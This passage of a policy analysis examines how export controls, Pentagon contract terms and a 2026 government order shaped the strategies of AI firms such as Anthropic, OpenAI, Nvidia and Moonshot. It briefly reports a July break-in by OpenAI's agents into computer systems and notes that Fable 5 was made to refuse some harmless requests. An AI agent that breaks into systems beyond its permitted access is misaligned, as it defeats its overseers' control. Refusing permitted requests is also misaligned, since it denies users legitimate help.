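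Chinese developers have much more reason to fear national-security measures than ordinary regulators. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to at least double if it loses all its overseas computing power. Foreign privacy regulators have done less damage. Italy blocked DeepSeek's app in January 2025, and South Korea stopped new downloads for about two months from February. People in both countries could still download DeepSeek's published model weights and run the model themselves.

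The comparison is harder for Chinese developers because their internet regulator can stop a launch, a general power that no American regulator has. Since August 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment and register a generative AI model before offering it widely to the public in China. But the requirement is known in advance, and hundreds of models have passed. Beijing's restrictions on Nvidia chips are harder to plan around and probably matter more to a developer that needs to train its next model.

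Export controls have most clearly hurt chip suppliers. Nvidia's H20 write-off equalled about a tenth of its revenue in that quarter. Its most expensive defeat by ordinary regulators was probably its failed purchase of the chip designer Arm, which collapsed in 2022 after the FTC sued to block it and regulators elsewhere objected. Nvidia recorded a charge of about $1.35 billion. AI-safety laws regulate models, so they barely affect chip suppliers. Yet Nvidia has kept growing despite losing most of its Chinese sales, because buyers elsewhere wanted its chips. The same rule would hurt a supplier with fewer other customers more.

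#### One control, different effects

A control that hurts one company can protect another. Limits on renting chips slow Moonshot and give OpenAI and Anthropic more time before a cheaper competitor matches them. Data centres in Asia that lose Chinese customers also have more capacity to rent to American ones. Zhou reports that Anthropic's prospectus warns that further changes to chip controls could affect the price and terms of computing power. But limits on Chinese demand can make computing power cheaper for American buyers.

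The restrictions on Nvidia's sales have a similar effect in China, where they protect Huawei from its strongest competitor. Beijing's own import limits also protect Huawei, but they hurt Chinese developers that would rather use Nvidia's chips. Some of the same measures therefore hurt both Nvidia, an American chipmaker, and Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer.

Ordinary regulation can also favour some firms over others. SB 53 and the RAISE Act place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which spares smaller competitors. Anthropic warned investors that strict rules in Western countries could let developers elsewhere release products faster. But a company with $17 billion in quarterly revenue can pay for compliance staff more easily than one that has just passed the threshold. During the 18 days of the June order, Anthropic could not have sold Fable 5 to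 the public however much it spent on compliance, while OpenAI could keep selling models to the same customers.

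## How US firms have changed their strategy

Since 2024, American AI firms have turned away Chinese customers, bought computing power from several suppliers, accepted the Pentagon's contract terms and withheld some models from the public. Each of these choices could protect a firm against a national-security measure, but most also make commercial sense. A choice counts as a strategic response only if the firm would probably not have made it without the threat. Timing is one clue, because a firm is unlikely to be responding to a threat that nobody had yet made. Giving up sales is another, because the firm must have some reason other than immediate profit.

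### Customers in China

ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products are unavailable in China, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). Chinese developers could still reach the models through OpenAI's API until July 2024, when the company began blocking traffic from countries it did not support. Microsoft kept offering OpenAI's models to business customers in China through its own cloud. No American law required OpenAI's block, because hosted access did not count as an export. OpenAI lost little by keeping ChatGPT out of China, where public chatbots need official approval that it had no realistic prospect of getting.

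In September 2025, Anthropic went further with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars any customer subject to control from China or another unsupported country, wherever the customer operates. The rule covers any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those countries. For example, a Chinese company might own 60% of a Singapore holding company that owns 60% of an app maker. The Chinese company's indirect stake in the app maker is only 36%, but it controls both companies, so the rule's wording on control probably excludes the app maker too.

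Anthropic's restriction on sales to Chinese firms was new because it depended on who owned the customer. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called it the first time an American AI company had limited sales to China, but OpenAI had imposed its own block earlier. According to The Decoder, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba were among the companies that could lose access.

An Anthropic executive told the *Financial Times* that the rule would cost the company low hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $5.6 billion that quarter, so a loss of $100 million to $300 million would have been roughly 2% to 5% of the total.

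The size of that sacrifice makes a purely commercial explanation less likely. But Anthropic acted before the government had threatened it, and more than three weeks before BIS extended the Entity List to companies half-owned by listed ones. Anthropic said that Chinese law could force Chinese-owned customers to share data or help intelligence agencies, and that these customers might distil its models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called for technology sanctions on China. Anthropic's rule therefore looks more like a mixture of conviction and protection against competitors than a response to a threat.

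The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk six months later, so if the company also hoped the rule would win it favour in Washington, it did not succeed. The rule also did not prepare Anthropic for the June 2026 order on its models, because a company can know who owns a customer without knowing the nationality of the customer's staff.

### Several suppliers of computing power

Anthropic must pay three cloud companies at least $276.2 billion between them, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. The payments fall due as the suppliers deliver. Anthropic also reportedly pays xAI $1.25 billion a month for computing power, as Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes. OpenAI announced deals on a similar scale in 2025, some of which its suppliers measure by the electricity the chips will draw:

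| Developer | Supplier | Size | Main chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Google | At least $121.3 billion | Google's TPUs |
| Anthropic | Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | Amazon's Trainium |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Nvidia's |
| Anthropic | xAI | Reportedly $1.25 billion a month | Nvidia's |
| OpenAI | Oracle | Reportedly $300 billion over about five years | Nvidia's |
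| OpenAI | Microsoft | $250 billion | Mostly Nvidia's |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts | AMD's |
| OpenAI | Broadcom | 10 gigawatts | OpenAI's own design |

Commercial reasons explain these deals well. Developers were short of chips, and a buyer with several suppliers can bargain over price. Some suppliers also help finance the purchases. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about 10% of its shares as the chips arrive. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Broadcom notes worth $42 billion cover Anthropic's chip rent, at 9% interest that compounds instead of falling due in cash. It also reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets.

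Reserving capacity early has helped Anthropic so far. Computing and infrastructure cost it about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the cost of the capacity it had already reserved (Zinner 2026, in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*). These commitments would become a burden if a government halted its best model for months.

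Having several suppliers would not have protected Anthropic if Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's ban on military contractors doing business with it had survived, because Google, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI all work for the Pentagon. Designing its own chips makes OpenAI less dependent on Nvidia, but the company still needs a foundry to make them and high-bandwidth memory.

### Where the data centres go

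Export rules have had a clearer effect on where firms build abroad. The United States has required a licence to send advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates since 2023. Under the Diffusion Rule, the country would also have had a quota of about 790 million TPP up to 2027, though companies with special authorisation could have exceeded it. On 22 May 2025, nine days after the Trump administration dropped that rule, OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. At about 2 kilowatts for each Blackwell chip, including its share of the other equipment, the cluster could hold 500,000 chips:

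500,000 × 36,000 = 18 billion TPP

18 billion ÷ 790 million ≈ 23 times the quota

The Emirates signed an AI partnership with the United States that month, which UAE Preferred calls the main framework for the two countries' work on AI. They also promised to invest in American data centres at least as large as those in the UAE. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips for G42, the Emirati company building the site, or about 7% of the number a full gigawatt of data-centre capacity could hold. OpenAI had commercial reasons to go there, including cheap energy and local investors, but its partners could build only as fast as American officials issued licences. The Gulf is also within range of the kind of Iranian drones that closed Qatar's main helium plant in March 2026.

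Most of the planned capacity is in the United States. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for American data centres. Anthropic followed in November with a $50 billion plan for Texas and New York, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company's prospectus includes plans for its own data centres. Chips bought and used in the United States need no export licence, but both firms had enough reason to build there anyway because it is their largest market.

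In Asia, OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK in October 2025 for data centres in South Korea. The companies also aimed to raise memory production for OpenAI to up to 900,000 wafers a month, in response to the memory shortage more than to any government threat. The November 2026 rule now favours American operators over local ones in Malaysia and four other countries.

### Which firms accepted the Pentagon's terms

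In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI to build prototypes for military use, as Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes. By mid-February 2026 the last three had agreed to lift the restrictions that apply to ordinary users for their unclassified work, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). The Pentagon then wanted "all lawful purposes" as the standard for classified work too. Anthropic refused, and its competitors accepted on different conditions:

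| Firm | Date in 2026 | Stated limits | Who controls the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | February | None made public | Not public |
| OpenAI | 27 February | No mass domestic surveillance, direction of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI |
| Google | April | Not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight | Google, which must adjust them at the government's request |
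| Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Reflection | 1 May | None made public | Not public |

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported xAI's deal with the Pentagon the day before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. OpenAI reached its deal the day the ultimatum expired. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) covers the May agreements, which brought the total to eight firms. According to the Miami Herald, the Pentagon said the companies had accepted "any lawful use".

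OpenAI published much of the wording of its Pentagon contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The weapons clause is narrower than the company's stated limit. It bars the Pentagon from using the company's system to direct autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and that policy does not always require a person to approve each strike. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force at signing, even if they later change.

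OpenAI also relies on technical limits. It runs the models only in the cloud, operates its own classifiers and has security-cleared staff monitor how the system works. The cloud restriction rules out use in weapons that must operate without a network connection, but perhaps not in a drone with a reliable data link.

Google has less control because its Pentagon contract gives it no right to "control or veto" lawful government decisions, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) quotes Alex Turner, a researcher at Google's AI laboratory, criticising the contract's limits as "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

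By OpenAI's own account, its deal counts at least partly as a strategic response. The company said it wanted to support the armed forces, but also to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI developers. It asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms, and opposed Anthropic's designation. The evidence that xAI and Google were responding strategically is weaker, because contracts for classified work also bring money and influence, and both companies were already negotiating before the government had punished anyone.

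By September, after Anthropic's refusal, about 90% of classified work had moved to other suppliers' models, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with the company (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael also said that relying on one model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, so Anthropic would probably have lost some of that work anyway.

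### Nvidia and Anthropic on opposite sides

Nvidia has lobbied against chip controls since before the Diffusion Rule, and Anthropic has lobbied for them. In April 2025 Anthropic asked the government to keep that rule, lower the number of chips some countries could buy without a licence, and spend more on enforcement. It described smugglers hiding chips in fake baby bumps and shipping them with live lobsters. Nvidia accused Anthropic of telling "tall tales". In January 2026, after President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

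Nvidia and Anthropic also have conflicting commercial interests. Nvidia wants more customers, while American developers benefit if fewer Chinese companies compete with them for chips and users. The Gain AI Act, a 2025 Senate proposal, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. Microsoft supported the proposal and Nvidia opposed it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. Despite its disagreement with Anthropic, Nvidia agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company.

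Nvidia's lobbying against chip controls is clearly a strategic response, since the company would have had no reason to lobby if nobody had proposed them. Anthropic's lobbying is less clearly a response, because the controls have never cut off its own chips. Anthropic wanted the government to use export powers against others, but BIS later used them against Anthropic's own models. Stanciuc reported that Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges criticism from influential political figures but says the company expects to keep speaking out and supporting political groups.

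### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia had signed. He called it "morally binding", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It has four parts, which Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, summarises:

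- Internal controls track what a model can do in sensitive fields such as biology, check its alignment and stop it from launching cyberattacks.
- A dedicated team runs those controls.
- An outside auditor checks that they work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees the team, reads the auditor's reports and follows up on problems.

The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed to form their teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by the end of the year. They also promised minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and aim to hold a board committee meeting by then. The controls must cover models that gain access to computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors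 to ‘monitor model safety’* that the commitments remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

Deutscher notes that the companies already had several of these practices, and the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July had given them a strong safety reason to improve. The outside auditor and the dates are better evidence of government pressure. California's SB 53, for example, requires developers to disclose how they manage risks but not to hire an outside auditor. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed on the dates with the companies, and Emil Michael is one of its vice-chairs. Executives therefore negotiated voluntary safety measures with officials who also influence national-security policy.

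The companies may also have had the more ordinary motive of delaying a strict law by accepting a light agreement. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Amodei called the accord "a start", while the presidential adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety.

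### Restricted releases, identity checks and model weights

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that would use it to find and repair flaws in their software. The company said the model was too good at hacking for a general release. It later extended the programme, Project Glasswing, to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Restricting the model also limited demand on Anthropic's scarce computing power, but the programme's focus on repairing software flaws fits the safety explanation better.

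There is no public sign that the government asked for the April restriction, although the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a month earlier. Some officials wanted access themselves, and Breaking Defense reported that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview by May despite the administration's attempted ban. In June, the Commerce Department decided which organisations could return to Mythos 5, so a restriction that Anthropic had chosen for safety reasons became partly a government decision.

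In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations for a government-issued identity document, from a country where its API is available, before they could use some of its most advanced models through the API. In February 2026 it added a separate check for people who want to use its models for advanced cybersecurity work. These checks make it harder to open fraudulent accounts for hacking or distillation, so they serve both safety and commercial purposes.

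These identity checks would not have satisfied an order like the one Anthropic received in June, because one employee's document can verify a whole organisation and a driving licence usually does not prove citizenship. If a firm collected every user's nationality, that would be clearer evidence that it was responding to export controls, since knowing nationality does little to stop an American hacker.

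Firms have also tightened the protection of model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls with its Claude Opus 4 model. It required a second person's approval for some access and limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. Such a limit gives the firm more time to notice a theft:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ permitted speed

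A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a million megabytes. If outbound data were limited to one megabyte a second, a thief would need a million seconds, or about 11.6 days, to copy it. A thief who found a second route out could do it faster.

Government pressure had less to do with these controls than with any other security measure firms have taken. Anthropic introduced them nine days after the government dropped the Diffusion Rule, which would have made weight security a condition for some exports. It was following its own safety policy, which required stronger protection once a model might help someone make biological or chemical weapons. It also had a commercial reason to protect the weights, its most valuable asset. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not claim they would stop the most capable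 governments.

### Whether the threat weakens safety limits

The Pentagon tried to obtain models with weaker limits. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that contract papers The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit include a request to OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A document dated 6 February and signed by both sides refers to the version of the contract with that clause. The request itself is undisputed, but OpenAI says the wording came from an earlier draft and that the company rejected it. A government lawyer confirmed that the papers were the final contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

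Google's agreement to adjust its filters is further evidence of this change, as is the weakness of staff protest. Fortune (2026) reported that Google gave up a Pentagon project in 2018 after employees objected, but went ahead with the classified deal in 2026 even though nearly 600 had signed a letter against it.

Firms had begun loosening limits on the use of their AI before Anthropic was threatened with designation. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024. Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance in February 2025. Anthropic offered to give up most of its remaining restrictions in autumn 2025. Contracts, competition and changing views about defence work are enough to explain these decisions.

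Some limits also survived or grew stronger. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build drone swarms in February 2026 after an internal ethics review, according to Tom's Hardware. The Decoder reported that customers criticised OpenAI's deal and that many turned to Claude. On 2 March OpenAI announced a new clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies, and said that the NSA would need a separate agreement to use its services. In this case public pressure worked against pressure from the Pentagon.

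The claim is therefore strongest for military uses, where the threat probably sped up a change already under way, but it does not hold for models that firms offer to the public. After the June order, Anthropic made Fable 5 refuse more requests, including some harmless ones. Officials wanted fewer refusals for soldiers and more for everyone else. A firm can meet both demands by using different safeguards for different customers.

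### Whether it supplies a discipline that ordinary law lacks

Penalties encourage precautions when careful firms face a lower risk of them. Suppose a firm's annual chance of a halt is p₁ without a certain precaution and p₂ with it. If a halt would cost L and the precaution costs C a year, the precaution pays for itself when:

(p₁ − p₂) × L > C

Take an 18-day halt that cuts Anthropic's sales by 20%. At its latest revenue of about $185 million a day, that would cost:

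$185 million × 0.20 × 18 ≈ $666 million

A precaution that lowered the annual chance of such a halt from 10% to 5% would be worth about $33 million a year. The largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so even a firm sure of being fined would have reason to spend no more than that to avoid it. Anthropic's response to the June order also supports the claim, because the company strengthened its safeguards in less than three weeks, and many lawsuits take longer than that to reach a first hearing.

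A large penalty gives a firm no reason to take a precaution that doesn't change its chance of being penalized. Anthropic's experience in 2026 gives other firms little reason to be cautious. The Pentagon excluded it for keeping two limits on military use. Amazon's researchers then reported a weakness in its safeguards. Safety systems depend on such reports, but this one led to a worldwide shutdown. A firm that sees this may test less openly or share fewer results with its partners.

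Ordinary law usually ties punishment more closely to conduct. If California wins its case against OpenAI over the July break-in, other developers will know better which safeguards a court expects. But a judgment may take years, and developers will release several generations of models in that time.

The White House accord could combine the speed of executive action with clearer standards, but so far it has no penalty for noncompliance. If a signatory misses the January deadline, officials could embarrass it or ask Congress for a binding law. They could not easily punish it with an export order or a supply-chain designation, because failing to hire an auditor is not in itself grounds for either.
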